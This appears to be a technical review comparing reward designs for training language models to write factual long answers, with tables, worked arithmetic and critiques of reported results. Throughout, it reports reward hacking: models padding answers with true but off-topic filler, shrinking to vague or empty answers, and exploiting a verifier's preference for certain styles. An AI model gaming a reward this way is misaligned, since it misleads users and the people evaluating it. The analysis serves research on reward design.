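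Li and colleagues trained the truthfulness model on supported and contradicted claims and left out claims without evidence. This is a weakness because most unsupported claims are inventions with no evidence for or against them. The version for the 14-billion-parameter model was right 83.5% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, but that figure doesn't show how well it scores these inventions.

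### Claim count and checklist compared

Li and colleagues used GRPO to train the distilled 14-billion-parameter model from the previous section with each reward. The table shows precision and recall, with K = 32 for LongWiki and K = 64 for the other two sets. The win rates are against the distilled model before GRPO training.

| Reward | LongWiki precision / recall | LongFact precision / recall | LongFact win rate | Factory precision / recall | Factory win rate |
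| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.532 / 0.503 | 0.760 / 0.403 | – | 0.286 / 0.138 | – |
| FActScore alone | 0.647 / 0.472 | 0.780 / 0.406 | 29.6% | 0.351 / 0.143 | 30.2% |
| FActScore + claim count | 0.568 / 0.616 | 0.757 / 0.652 | 70.3% | 0.361 / 0.213 | 61.5% |
| KLCF | 0.597 / 0.663 | 0.783 / 0.668 | 79.3% | 0.383 / 0.221 | 66.5% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the claim count to FActScore, which raised recall on all three sets and increased the win rate from about 30% to between 60% and 70%. On LongWiki, precision was eight points lower than with FActScore alone, but still higher than before training. On Factory, precision rose slightly along with recall.

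KLCF then improved on the claim-count run by much less, gaining two to three points of precision, one to five points of recall, and five to nine points of win rate. Its F1@64 on Factory was slightly lower (0.242 compared with 0.247), but that difference could easily be chance. FActScore alone still gave the highest precision on LongWiki and on biographies, where it reached 57.6%, compared with 55.7% for KLCF and 53.9% for the claim count.

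The LongWiki F1 scores, 0.651 for KLCF and 0.610 for the claim-count run, are too high if the table's precision, recall and F1 are all averaged over the same answers. In that case, average F1 can't exceed the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, which is 0.628 for KLCF and 0.591 for the claim-count run. The columns may average over different sets of answers, so precision and recall are safer to compare than F1 here.

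KLCF's general quality reward is unlikely to explain its high win rates. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, without that reward, the judge still preferred the trained model's LongFact answers 97.6% of the time. Recall rose from 0.412 to 0.686 and precision from 0.788 to 0.808. The judge was instructed to consider comprehensiveness, so the fuller answers probably account for much of the preference.

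In one published example, both models were asked who the lawyer Amal Clooney is. The original chat model gave the wrong birth date, Oxford college and American law school, and the trained model got all three right. Its answer was also much longer, and many of the additions were general, such as the statement that she often speaks at international forums.

The checklist rewards had little effect on recall in offline training. When Li and colleagues used them to choose answer pairs for DPO, LongWiki recall went from 0.503 to 0.505, while precision rose from 0.532 to 0.584.

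### Changing the weights

Li and colleagues also trained the raw Qwen2.5-14B model with six sets of reward weights. The table lists them in order of truthfulness weight. The win rates compare each trained model with the raw model given ten worked examples in its prompt.

| Weights: recall, precision, truthfulness | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact recall | Factory precision | Factory win rate |
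| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.614 | 0.314 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.424 | 0.678 | 0.729 | 0.266 | 81.5% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.490 | 0.695 | 0.748 | 0.258 | 79.3% |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.692 | 0.781 | 0.323 | 70.3% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 (chosen) | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.776 | 0.350 | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.679 | 0.434 | 0.642 | 0.435 | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.724 | 0.369 | 0.633 | 0.492 | 15.3% |

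The first trained model's results show why the checklist isn't enough by itself. Two thirds of its factual reward was for precision on the checklist, yet its overall precision fell slightly on LongWiki and more clearly on Factory. That part of the reward did not penalise false claims about anything outside the checklist.

Recall seems to depend mostly on whether the reward includes a recall term at all. On LongWiki, recall stays between 0.68 and 0.70 as the truthfulness weight goes from 0 to 1/2, then drops to 0.434 when the recall reward is removed. On LongFact, recall rises before it falls. Li and colleagues describe a steady trade-off in which more weight on truthfulness raises precision and lowers recall, which fits the precision figures for LongWiki but not the recall figures. A recall weight between 0 and 1/4 might keep most of the recall and allow higher precision, but they didn't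 test one.

The chosen weights are a reasonable compromise, though not the best on every measure. The setting with a recall weight of 0.4 had a slightly higher F1@64 on LongFact (0.737 compared with 0.733) and higher win rates. The published sweep uses the same test sets as the main comparison, so the chosen weights may be partly fitted to them.

With the chosen weights, the truthfulness reward reached about 0.95 during training, but only 55% of the trained model's claims on LongWiki and 70% of those on LongFact were supported. Easier training questions could explain part of the gap, because most came from ELI5, where even the raw model's claims were usually supported. The truthfulness model may also give high scores to plausible claims that no document confirms.

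On Factory, models with higher precision almost always had lower win rates. The judge preferred the checklist-only model's answers 81.5% of the time, although only 27% of their claims were supported. It preferred the truthfulness-only model's answers 15.3% of the time, although 49% of their claims were supported. Choosing the reward weights by win rate would therefore have selected one of the least accurate models in the sweep.

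## Adding terms for detail and relevance

Under every reward that uses only the claim counts, the mostly off-topic answer D scores higher than the solid answer B. The Meta study therefore adds a judge model's verdict to smoothed precision, along with a bonus for the number of supported claims:

R = S/(T+1) + λ · log(1+S) + μ · J

J is 1 if the judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the sizes of the detail and relevance bonuses, respectively.

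A response that breaks the required format gets a reward of −1, whatever its content. The format puts the model's reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, and only the answer goes to the verifier and the judge. A false statement in the reasoning therefore doesn't lower the reward unless it also appears in the answer.

If one malformed answer gets −1 and the other three in its group get about 0.9, those three all have advantages near +0.48, and the differences between them hardly matter. The Meta team fine-tuned the model on the format before GRPO, which should make such groups rare.

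### The Leon Wildes answer

The Meta team saw the problem with off-topic facts in an early experiment, when it asked a model who Leon Wildes is. The model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and offered to provide information on immigration law. It then listed many correct facts on that subject.

Smoothed precision adds 1 to the denominator, which gives the model a reason to pad when it knows very little. If the model had stopped after the one fact it knew about Wildes, its smoothed precision would have been 1/2. Adding 30 true statements about immigration law would have raised it to 31/32, or 0.97. Under plain precision, both answers would score 1.

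A detail bonus makes the incentive stronger. With λ = 0.1, the short reply would get 0.57 and the padded one 1.32.

### How the logarithm works

With a logarithm, each additional supported claim adds less to the reward than the one before. If the logarithm is natural and λ is 0.1, the sixth supported claim adds 0.015 and the thirty-first adds 0.003. Doubling the number of supported claims in a long answer adds about 0.07, the same as raising precision by about seven percentage points. With λ = 0.01, doubling adds only about 0.007.

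If the judge's verdict stays the same, the break-even probability becomes

p* = [S/(T+1)] / [1 + λ · (T+2) · log((S+2)/(S+1))]

The numerator is the break-even value for smoothed precision, and the detail bonus lowers it through the denominator. For answer B, p* is 0.86 without the bonus, 0.85 with λ = 0.01 and 0.77 with λ = 0.1. The larger weight makes it worthwhile to add a claim with an 80% chance of passing.

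For long answers, the denominator is close to 1 + λ/P, where P is the answer's precision. The length drops out because one more claim changes both the logarithm and the precision less as the answer grows. A bonus of λ·S, without the logarithm, would favour guessing more as the answer grew. With λ = 0.01, it would lower the break-even to 0.70 for B and to 0.62 for an answer twice as long with the same precision.

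The approximation also shows that the bonus matters most on hard questions. With λ = 0.1, it lowers the break-even by about 10% for an answer with 90% precision and by almost 30% for one with 25% precision.

In the earlier example, where each claim is two percentage points less likely to pass than the one before, smoothed precision was highest for an answer with nine claims. Adding the detail bonus with λ = 0.1 raises this to 14 claims, the last with a 73% chance of passing. F1@64 gave 38 claims, so even the larger detail weight lengthens the answer much less than a high K does.

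### How the judge decides

The judge during training is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that the Meta team started from. In a single call, it writes its own answer to the question, compares that with the answer from the model in training, and picks the better one. The team therefore does not need a separate copy of the model to generate reference answers. The team did not test a stronger judge.

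The judge must pick the answer that follows the user's instructions better and has the higher quality, without verifying facts or letting length influence the decision. Keeping fact-checking separate makes sense, since an 8-billion-parameter model is a poor fact-checker. But the judge can see the other answer when it writes its own, so it can borrow from that answer, which may make the comparison less independent than it looks.

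J has only two values, so a narrow win adds as much reward as a clear one. In a GRPO group, the term changes the advantages only when the verdicts differ. If the judge prefers two of the four answers and μ is 0.1, the advantage rises by 0.05 for those two and falls by 0.05 for the others.

Li and colleagues also give their general quality reward a weight of 0.1, but they use a preference model's score as the reward. A graded score can distinguish between two answers that would both win or both lose against a reference.

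The table scores the four example answers with μ = 0.1, assuming that the judge prefers only B and C to the reference.

| Answer | Reward, λ = 0.01 | Advantage | Reward, λ = 0.1 | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, short (5 of 5 supported) | 0.851 | −0.058 | 1.013 | −0.148 |
| B, solid (18 of 20) | 0.987 | +0.077 | 1.252 | +0.091 |
| C, long (30 of 40) | 0.866 | −0.044 | 1.175 | +0.014 |
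| D, mostly off the subject (19 of 20) | 0.935 | +0.025 | 1.204 | +0.043 |

B now ranks first at both settings because the judge's relevance bonus of 0.1 is about twice D's 0.048 lead over B in smoothed precision. D still has a positive advantage, so the update makes answers like D somewhat more likely even though the judge rejected it. The larger detail weight turns C's advantage from negative to positive.

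The judge also doesn't discourage padding until its verdict changes. If B gains ten true but general statements and the judge still prefers it, its smoothed precision rises from 0.857 to 0.903. If B eventually loses the judge's preference because of padding, it would need 49 such statements to make up for the lost 0.1 at λ = 0, about 36 at λ = 0.01, and only 12 at λ = 0.1. A high detail weight can therefore let padding raise the reward again despite the judge.

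### Testing the terms in combination

The Meta team trained the same fine-tuned model with different combinations of the reward terms. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with those of the original Llama model. The results are averages over six test sets.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision + detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
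| Precision + relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward combining precision and detail gave the highest precision and the lowest win rate. Training on precision alone gave 69.7% precision, 30.0 supported claims and a 43.5% win rate. Adding the detail bonus raised both precision and the number of supported claims. The gain in precision is surprising, because a bonus for more claims should make the model less careful.

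The Meta team looked at the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Such statements can raise precision because they are easier to get right than specific ones. For example, a model that is unsure when an immigration lawyer was born can still correctly say that immigration lawyers handle visa applications. The claim counts fit this explanation. Answers had 8.3 more supported claims with the detail bonus than with precision alone, but only 0.4 more unsupported ones. If these differences are treated as added claims, about 95% of the added claims were supported, a much higher share than in the rest of the answer.

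The same detail bonus had a different effect when the reward already included the relevance term. It added 3.8 supported claims and 2.0 unsupported ones, so only about two thirds of the extra claims were supported, and precision fell by a point. A likely reason is that the judge lowered the reward for off-topic statements, so more of the extra claims had to be about the subject, where the model was less certain.

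Raising λ to 0.1 then added another 11.4 supported claims and 4.2 unsupported ones. About 73% of the added claims were therefore supported, and the win rate fell below half. The higher supported share and the lower win rate both suggest that padding had returned, and the Meta team interprets the result the same way.

The detail bonus is small enough to warrant caution about the precision-plus-detail run. With λ = 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only 0.0024 to the reward, equivalent to about a quarter of a point of precision. Yet precision in that run was 4.8 points higher than in the precision-only run. The effect of a small bonus can accumulate over thousands of updates, especially when the answers in a group have similar precision. But two training runs can also differ by chance, and the Meta study reports no repeated runs that would show how large such differences usually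 are.

The evidence for the relevance term is stronger, because adding it raised the win rate both with and without the detail bonus. With λ = 0.01, the win rate rose from 36.9% to 51.8%, while precision fell by 7.4 points and the number of supported claims fell by 5.5. Some of the lost precision probably came from padding, so losing it may not have made the answers worse.

### The main model leaves out the detail term

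The Meta study's main results come from the model trained with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so its reward included precision and relevance but not detail. This model's hallucination rate was 23.1 points lower, and it made 23% more supported claims. The abstract reports these figures after describing a reward that combines precision, detail and relevance, so a reader could easily credit all three. The Meta team also considers λ = 0.01 reasonable for users who want more detail and can accept some loosely related information.

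The revision of July 2026 does not seem to have changed the paper's headline result or basic design. Its headline figures match those in the abstract published by ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper for 2026. Luo and colleagues, who retested the reward in a paper written two months before the revision, describe the same three parts.

The table gives precision, supported claims and win rate for the main model and the two baselines that the Meta team trained on stored answers. FAVA and FactBench are also benchmarks of questions that call for factual answers. The Meta study uses only the hard parts of Factory and FactBench.

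| Test set | Original model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned + DPO | Fine-tuned + GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact | 60.0% / 36.8 | 75.1% / 26.2 / 55.7% | 79.7% / 32.4 / 47.2% | 79.4% / 37.2 / 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% / 30.7 | 62.1% / 18.5 / 49.0% | 70.5% / 26.6 / 33.7% | 70.3% / 30.8 / 51.3% |
| Alpaca-Fact | 60.2% / 30.7 | 70.1% / 22.9 / 43.1% | 79.2% / 33.9 / 32.5% | 79.7% / 36.9 / 50.4% |
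| Biography | 25.9% / 10.3 | 36.5% / 8.9 / 56.5% | 46.6% / 12.1 / 48.3% | 47.1% / 14.8 / 59.8% |
| Factory, hard | 22.2% / 7.8 | 26.6% / 7.1 / 54.9% | 50.9% / 16.4 / 30.1% | 54.8% / 20.2 / 47.1% |
| FactBench, hard | 53.3% / 28.3 | 65.1% / 21.3 / 47.0% | 79.7% / 33.0 / 35.0% | 77.1% / 34.3 / 52.8% |
| Published average | 45.0% / 23.5 | 55.9% / 17.5 / 51.0% | 67.8% / 25.7 / 37.8% | 68.1% / 29.0 / 54.4% |

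Precision rose by 19 to 33 points on every test set. The gain in supported claims was much less even, with almost none on LongFact and FAVA and about two fifths of the total on Factory alone.

(The published average of 23.5 supported claims for the original model doesn't match the six figures above it, which average 24.1. With 24.1 as the starting point, the increase is 20%, not 23%. The other averages in the table are consistent with their columns.)

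The Factory result deserves some suspicion. The trained model made 20.2 supported claims per answer, compared with 7.8 for the original model and 10.9 for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters and had a precision of 22.3%. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to know twice as much about obscure subjects as one more than 80 times its size, and this training gave it no documents to learn from. The judge also preferred its Factory answers less than half the time. A plausible explanation is that the model answered hard questions with safe general facts, as in the Leon Wildes answer, even with the relevance term in the reward. The published counts don't separate relevant claims from irrelevant ones, so they can't be used to test this explanation.

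These doubts apply less to the biography results. On biographies, the trained model made fewer supported claims than DeepSeek V3 (14.8 compared with 24.0), but its precision was higher (47.1% compared with 39.8%). It also won 59.8% of comparisons with the original model.

### What the offline baselines add

The prompt that produced the fine-tuning answers may help explain why the fine-tuned model made so few supported claims. It includes two handwritten examples of careful reasoning, one about the Haymarket Riot of 1886 and one about a French cave with prehistoric paintings. Both examples list recalled details, mark some as doubtful and leave those out of the answer. The fine-tuned model's win rate was still 51.0%, so the judge did not rate its answers worse for being brief.

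For DPO, the Meta team sampled ten answers to each of 4,000 questions and paired the two with the largest difference in precision. The difference had to exceed 0.1, and the answers' lengths could differ by no more than about 10%. Without the length rule, the more accurate answer would usually be the shorter one, and the model could learn to write less. About 3,700 questions had a suitable pair.

DPO almost matched GRPO on average precision and was slightly better on LongFact, FAVA and FactBench. But it produced fewer supported claims and had a much lower win rate (37.8% compared with 54.4%).

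The Meta team credits both its reward and online training for GRPO's advantage over DPO, but this comparison doesn't separate them, because the DPO pairs depended on precision alone while the GRPO reward also had the relevance term. The precision-only GRPO run is a fairer comparison, and its win rate of 43.5% was 5.7 points higher than DPO's. Adding the relevance term brought another 10.9 points, about two thirds of the total difference. A DPO run whose pairs also took the judge's preference into account would show how much of the remaining third persists.

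### What the judge measures

The relevance term measures relevance only indirectly. Clarity, structure and tone also affect which answer the judge picks as better, so a well-organised answer with some padding may beat a plain one that stays on the subject. The Meta team describes the term as a check on general quality as well as relevance, and doesn't report how often the training judge detects off-topic answers.

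The final win rate also measures something close to what the model was trained on. During training, the model earned a bonus when a judge preferred its answer to the original Llama model's, and the evaluation measures how often GPT-4o prefers its answers to the original model's. GPT-4o is a much stronger judge and was given a different prompt, which gives some protection against tricks that only work on the training judge, but less against habits that language models in general tend to rate highly. No human readers compared the answers, so it is unknown whether people would agree with the 54.4% win rate.

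Amatya and colleagues measured padding directly by counting "filler claims", which are supported but don't address the prompt. They found these in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that answers at length. On biographies, the reward in their reproduction of the Meta method rose with the number of filler claims, even with the relevance term, because the factuality term was much larger. Their training run barely changed the model, so it isn't evidence of how much filler a full run would produce. But it does show that a padded answer can earn a higher reward than a focused one, as the arithmetic for answer B suggests.

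Other researchers have since tried to reward coverage of the question more directly. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) compares rubrics that list what the user asked for with a baseline that keeps the detail and relevance terms but replaces precision with a yes-or-no factuality check. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) redefines precision as the share of an answer's units that a grader finds correct and necessary. Its reward is a weighted harmonic mean of this precision and the share of the rubric that the answer covers. If only eight of answer D's 20 claims were correct and necessary, its precision would be 0.40 instead of 0.95, and each further fact about the profession would lower it.

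## Scoring zero for any contradicted claim

An answer with one wrong date can still score 0.9 or more under most of the rewards described so far, because they give partial credit. The Binary RAR study gives none. RAR stands for retrieval-augmented reward, and the reward has only two values:

R = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents

R = 0 if it finds any

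No further term rewards detail or relevance.

### One check of the whole answer

A program splits the web pages stored for each prompt into 512-token passages. After the model writes an answer, the program ranks the passages with BM25, a standard search formula that favours texts sharing many words with the query, especially rare ones. The verifier, the language model Qwen3-32B, receives the prompt, the answer and the eight top-ranked passages. In a single pass, it gives a brief reason and outputs 0 or 1, without listing individual claims.

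The verifier is instructed to count wrong dates, names, places, causes and attributions as errors. Leaving out information isn't an error. An answer that admits ignorance contradicts nothing, so it also earns a reward of 1.

An answer full of invented claims can earn 1 if the passages don't cover them. This standard is looser than the one in the paper's abstract, where an answer earns 1 only if it is "entirely factually correct".

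The binary verifier checks an answer against eight passages, which total at most 4,096 tokens however long the answer is. The VeriScore reward that the Binary RAR team trained as a comparison used four passages of 256 tokens for each claim, or up to about 30,000 tokens for an answer with 30 claims. The binary verifier may therefore miss contradictions in a long answer that covers many subjects, because the passage that would expose an error isn't among the eight.

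Of the four example answers, A and D score 1, and B and C score 0. If they form a GRPO group and we divide by the standard deviation, as the Binary RAR study does, A and D get advantages of +1, and B and C get −1. B scores 0 because of one wrong detail, while D scores 1 even though it is mostly off-topic and has one claim without evidence. C has four contradictions, and correcting three of them would not change its score.

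The division also gives a rare success a lot of weight. If only one of eight answers passes, its advantage is +2.65, and each of the other seven has −0.38. On a hard question, the one answer that passes may well be the shortest, so the update would strongly reinforce brevity there. (If all eight fail, every advantage is zero.)

### Why long answers rarely pass

Suppose each claim has the same probability q of being contradicted, independently of the others. An answer with n claims scores 1 only if all n of them escape, so its expected reward is

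(1 − q)ⁿ

The table gives this probability for three lengths.

| Claims in the answer | q = 0.025 | q = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 88% | 59% |
| 14 | 70% | 23% |
| 30 | 47% | 4% |

Both values of q are realistic, being close to the contradiction rates in the KLCF study's two sets of claims.

Adding a claim multiplies the expected reward by 1 − q. A claim with no risk leaves the expected reward unchanged and any other claim lowers it, so no claim is certain enough to raise it. In the earlier example, where each claim was less certain than the one before, the best answer had nine claims under smoothed precision and 38 under F1@64. Under the binary reward, the best answer has no claims if even the safest one carries some risk.

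The riskier a claim is, the stronger the incentive to drop it. Removing a claim with a 50% risk of contradiction doubles the answer's chance of passing, while removing one with a 2% risk raises that chance by only about a fiftieth. The largest gains come from dropping the claims the model is least sure of, which is what a factuality reward should encourage. But even after those are gone, the formula still rewards dropping fairly safe claims.

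Assuming that errors are independent makes long answers look worse than they probably are, because errors tend to cluster. A model that confuses two people with the same name gets many details wrong at once, but it may get almost everything right about a famous person.

Suppose q is 0.01 for the well-known half of the people in a test set and 0.19 for the other half. The average is still 0.10, but 37% of 30-claim answers pass instead of 4%. For the well-known half, cutting the answer from 30 claims to 14 raises the chance of passing from 74% to 87%. For the other half, the same cut raises it from 0.2% to 5%, a much larger relative gain. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a model could learn to shorten its answers mainly where it knows little.

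### Fewer unsupported claims in biographies

The Binary RAR study reports the average number of claims Qwen3-8B made per answer on Biography before and after training. The table also lists the unsupported claims and hallucination rates calculated from those averages.

| Biography, Qwen3-8B | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | 30.0 | 13.6 |
| Supported claims | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Unsupported claims | 21.2 | 5.0 |
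| Hallucination rate calculated from these averages | 70.7% | 36.8% |
| Reported hallucination rate | 76.2% | 45.8% |

The answers lost more than half their claims, but the number of supported claims barely changed. If the model had dropped claims at random, about four of the remaining 13.6 would have been supported, but 8.6 were. The model therefore dropped mostly unsupported claims, and its answers are far from the empty ones that would maximise the reward.

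The Binary RAR team concludes that the model drops statements it is uncertain about and keeps the rest. The averages fit this account, but the model could also have replaced some specific true details with safer ones. In one published example, Qwen3-8B made errors about Connecticut and Rhode Island before training. The trained model avoided those errors and added other states named after royalty, so training can add claims as well as remove them.

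Unsupported claims fell sharply even though the reward penalises only contradictions, probably because the model can't predict which of its guesses the stored passages will cover. If it guesses where an engineer studied, for example, it risks a penalty because a passage might name a different university. Penalising the guesses that the verifier catches could therefore make the model guess less in general. Even so, more than a third of the claims in the trained model's biographies were still unsupported.

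The reported hallucination rates are higher than the rates calculated from the average counts, both before and after training. The two can differ if the reported rates are averages of each answer's rate. FActScore, whose definition of precision the Binary RAR study follows, scores each answer and then averages the scores, so an answer with five claims counts as much as one with 50.

For example, suppose one answer has 15 supported claims out of 25, and another has none out of five. Their hallucination rates are 40% and 100%, which average 70%, but the rate calculated from the average counts is 50%, because 15 of the 30 claims are supported. In the Biography results, the reported rates are also higher than those calculated from the average counts, which suggests that answers with fewer claims tended to be less accurate.

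Answers without any claims can widen the gap. Amatya and colleagues give such answers a precision of zero in their evaluation, so a refusal lowers average precision as much as an answer containing only false claims. The Binary RAR paper doesn't state how it scores answers without claims.

### What the KL penalty protects

Adding a claim never raises the expected reward, so the formula gives the model no incentive to include facts. Only the KL penalty in the training objective discourages empty answers, because it keeps the model close to its starting version, which gave fuller answers.

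The same problem arises with binary rewards in general. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that without a penalty, every model whose answers always pass has the same expected reward, so a model that always gives one safe answer scores as well as one that gives a wide range of accurate answers.

With a KL penalty of weight β, there is a single best distribution of answers, in which

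new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(R/β)

All passing answers have R = 1, so their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor and stay in the same proportions. As β approaches zero, the best distribution approaches the starting model's distribution with all failing answers removed. The ICML version of the Binary RAR study similarly claims, on theoretical grounds, that the method makes answers with errors less likely and preserves the distribution of error-free ones.

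Answers can still get shorter on average when the relative probabilities of error-free answers stay the same. Suppose the starting model writes 30-claim and 14-claim answers equally often, and q is 0.10. About 4% of the long answers and 23% of the short ones pass. If filtering removes the rest, 84% of the remaining answers are short. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore write shorter answers on average, without having learned to prefer one error-free answer to another.

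Dymetman also derives how often the best distribution passes. If a share A of the starting model's answers pass, the share after training is

A · e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A · e^(1/β))

Going from 10% to 90% requires a β of about 0.23. The Binary RAR study uses 0.001 and 0.003, for which the formula gives almost exactly 100%. In this ideal case, the two settings would produce practically the same model, but the study found a clear difference between them. GRPO averages over tokens and rescales rewards, so its β may not mean the same thing as the β in the formula. The trained model may also end up far from the ideal distribution.

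Dymetman argues that a language model is likely to end up far from the ideal when β is small. The model can easily learn to repeat a few passing answers, but keeping the full range of passing answers in their original proportions is much harder. With a small β, even a slight gain in the pass rate outweighs a large loss of variety.

Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model that writes sequences of three symbols, choosing each symbol based only on the previous one. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The trained model put 97% of its probability on three of those nine when β was 0.2, and on only one when β was 0.1.

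Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a proof, and the experiment involves no factual text. In factual writing, a model could easily collapse to brief answers in this way, because it can use the same cautious sentence pattern for many different questions.

### The setting that produced short, empty answers

The Binary RAR team tested the KL penalty by training with different values of its coefficient, β. At β = 0.001, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers, which lowered the hallucination rate but also the win rate on AlpacaEval. At β = 0.003, the answers stayed informative and the win rate held up.

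Neither the main text nor the appendix names the model used in this test, and the appendix doesn't list a separate β for the test. The main runs used a β of 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, the value that failed in the test, and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B.

Judging by the settings and scores, the test probably used the 4B model. If it had used the 8B model, the main 8B run should have produced short, empty answers too. But that model's AlpacaEval score fell only from 54.7 to 53.9, compared with a fall to 42.2 under the VeriScore reward.

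If so, a penalty that was strong enough for the larger model was too weak for the smaller one. Researchers who use the reward with another model can't assume the same value of β will work. Dymetman similarly points out that the same β leads to different pass rates depending on how often the starting model's answers already pass.

As another safeguard in the main runs, the Binary RAR team stopped training if a checkpoint's score fell by more than 10% on any benchmark of general usefulness, such as AlpacaEval. A run that drifted towards empty answers would probably have triggered this rule. The main results therefore show how the reward performs with both a KL penalty and a stopping rule, but not how much each contributed.

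Short answers also appeared in early runs for *From Refuse to Richness*, which used GRPO to train a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters on a reward for factuality alone. Answer length dropped sharply within a few training steps, as the model learned to avoid unsupported sentences by writing less. The researchers now give a fixed penalty to any answer too short to check meaningfully. This penalty discourages the shortest answers but gives the model no incentive to add detail beyond the minimum length.

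*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a stricter all-or-nothing term and no KL penalty. The term is 1 if reference material supports every claim and 0 if even one claim lacks evidence. Of the four example answers, only A would score 1.

The stricter rule makes long answers much less likely to pass. In the KLCF data on everyday questions, 85.7% of claims are supported. At that rate, and if claims were independent, a 14-claim answer would have a 12% chance of passing under this rule, compared with 70% if only contradicted claims made it fail. The term is one part of a composite reward, so any incentive to write a full answer has to come from the other parts.

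### Three other ways to score the checks

The Binary RAR team also trained with three alternative rewards, to find out which features of the original mattered:

- Binary VeriScore gives 1 or 0 depending on whether the share of supported claims reaches 0.5.
- Conflict-only VeriScore is the share of claims that the documents don't contradict.
- Rating-based RAR uses the same verifier and whole-answer check as the binary reward, but the verifier gives a score from 0 to 10.

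The table applies them to the four example answers. Its ratings follow the verifier's instructions, but a real verifier could give different ones.

| Answer | Contradicted claims | Binary RAR | Binary VeriScore | Conflict-only VeriScore | Rating-based RAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, short | 0 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 8–10 |
| B, solid | 1 of 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 3–4 |
| C, long | 4 of 40 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0–2 |
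| D, mostly off the subject | 0 of 20 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 8–10 |

All three led to worse results on general usefulness than the original reward. The Binary RAR team found that a cut-off of 0.5 left the reward sensitive to the style of the answer. All four example answers pass this test, so the model would learn nothing from them as a group. On hard questions, where most answers fall below the cut-off, this binary reward could still encourage padding, because a model could pass by adding safe general claims until half of the total were supported.

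An advantage of conflict-only VeriScore is that a failed search does not affect training. If none of the retrieved documents are related to the answers, no claim is contradicted and every answer gets the same score. But the model learned to add correct, less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Such statements raise the reward because it is the share of claims without a contradiction. If C gained 40 harmless statements, its reward would rise from 0.90 to 0.95, although its four errors would still be there.

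The 0-to-10 rating separates B from C, which the binary reward can't do. However, the verifier rated certain styles of writing higher, and the model exploited this. Dividing by the standard deviation may have made the problem worse. Suppose four answers contain no errors and the verifier rates them 8, 9, 9 and 10. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, even if the ratings differ only because some answers sound more confident. With the binary reward, all four would score 1 and have an advantage of zero.

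The Binary RAR team concludes that its reward works because it judges the answer as a whole and gives only two scores. The run with ratings supports the second reason, because it kept the whole-answer check and changed the scale. The evidence for the first reason is weaker, because Binary VeriScore checks claims separately but also requires support and tolerates errors in up to half of the claims. A cleaner test would check each claim separately and give 0 if any were contradicted.

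### How far the binary score resists reward hacking

The Binary RAR paper argues that a binary reward "inherently resists reward hacking" because stylistic changes earn no partial credit. The lay summary of the ICML version makes the stronger claim that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers". Luo and colleagues, who used the reward as a baseline, call its signal sparse but robust.

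The argument holds for padding. Adding true but general statements to answer B raises its smoothed precision, while its binary reward stays at 0 because the wrong detail remains. Adding statements to an answer that already passes can only leave its reward at 1 or lower it to 0. A more polished style doesn't raise the reward either, unless it affects whether the verifier detects an error.

With β at 0.001, the model in the KL test shortened its answers, which the original paper describes as reward hacking. The lay summary is therefore wrong to rule this out as a general statement about the reward. The Biography and AlpacaEval results show that the method can avoid the problem, but those runs also used a KL penalty and a stopping rule.

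Vague answers can raise the reward in the same way. If a model isn't sure when someone was born, "in the 1950s" is less likely to conflict with a document than an exact date. The verifier counts partial information as correct, so a correct vague answer earns 1, the same as a correct exact date. In one example from the paper, the model trained with the binary reward gave more detailed guidance than the one trained with VeriScore. However, one pair of answers is weak evidence, and the study doesn't measure how specific the claims were before and after training.

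A mistaken verdict also affects the score more under a binary reward. Suppose the verifier wrongly finds a contradiction in 1% of correct claims, independently of one another. An answer with 30 claims, all correct, would then score 0 about 26% of the time, and one with 14 would do so about 13% of the time. Under a reward based on the share of claims without a contradiction, the same mistakes would lower either answer's average score by only one percentage point. False alarms under a binary reward would therefore further encourage shorter answers, even when every claim was true.

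## Rewarding each claim separately with PPO

Under the binary reward, one wrong detail in answer B also makes the model less likely to generate the answer's 18 supported claims. With PPO, each verdict can instead become a separate reward, placed at the end of the claim or sentence it concerns.

If a supported claim earns +1 and an unsupported one −1, and PPO's value model gives the next claim a 70% chance of support, the expected reward is 0.4. A supported claim therefore earns 0.6 more than predicted, and an unsupported one 1.4 less. PPO credits this difference to the claim's last token and a shrinking share of it to earlier tokens, but none to tokens after the claim. If the share shrinks by 5% per token, a token 14 places earlier gets about half. If the value model lowers its prediction as soon as a doubtful date appears, the date's tokens receive most of the negative advantage.

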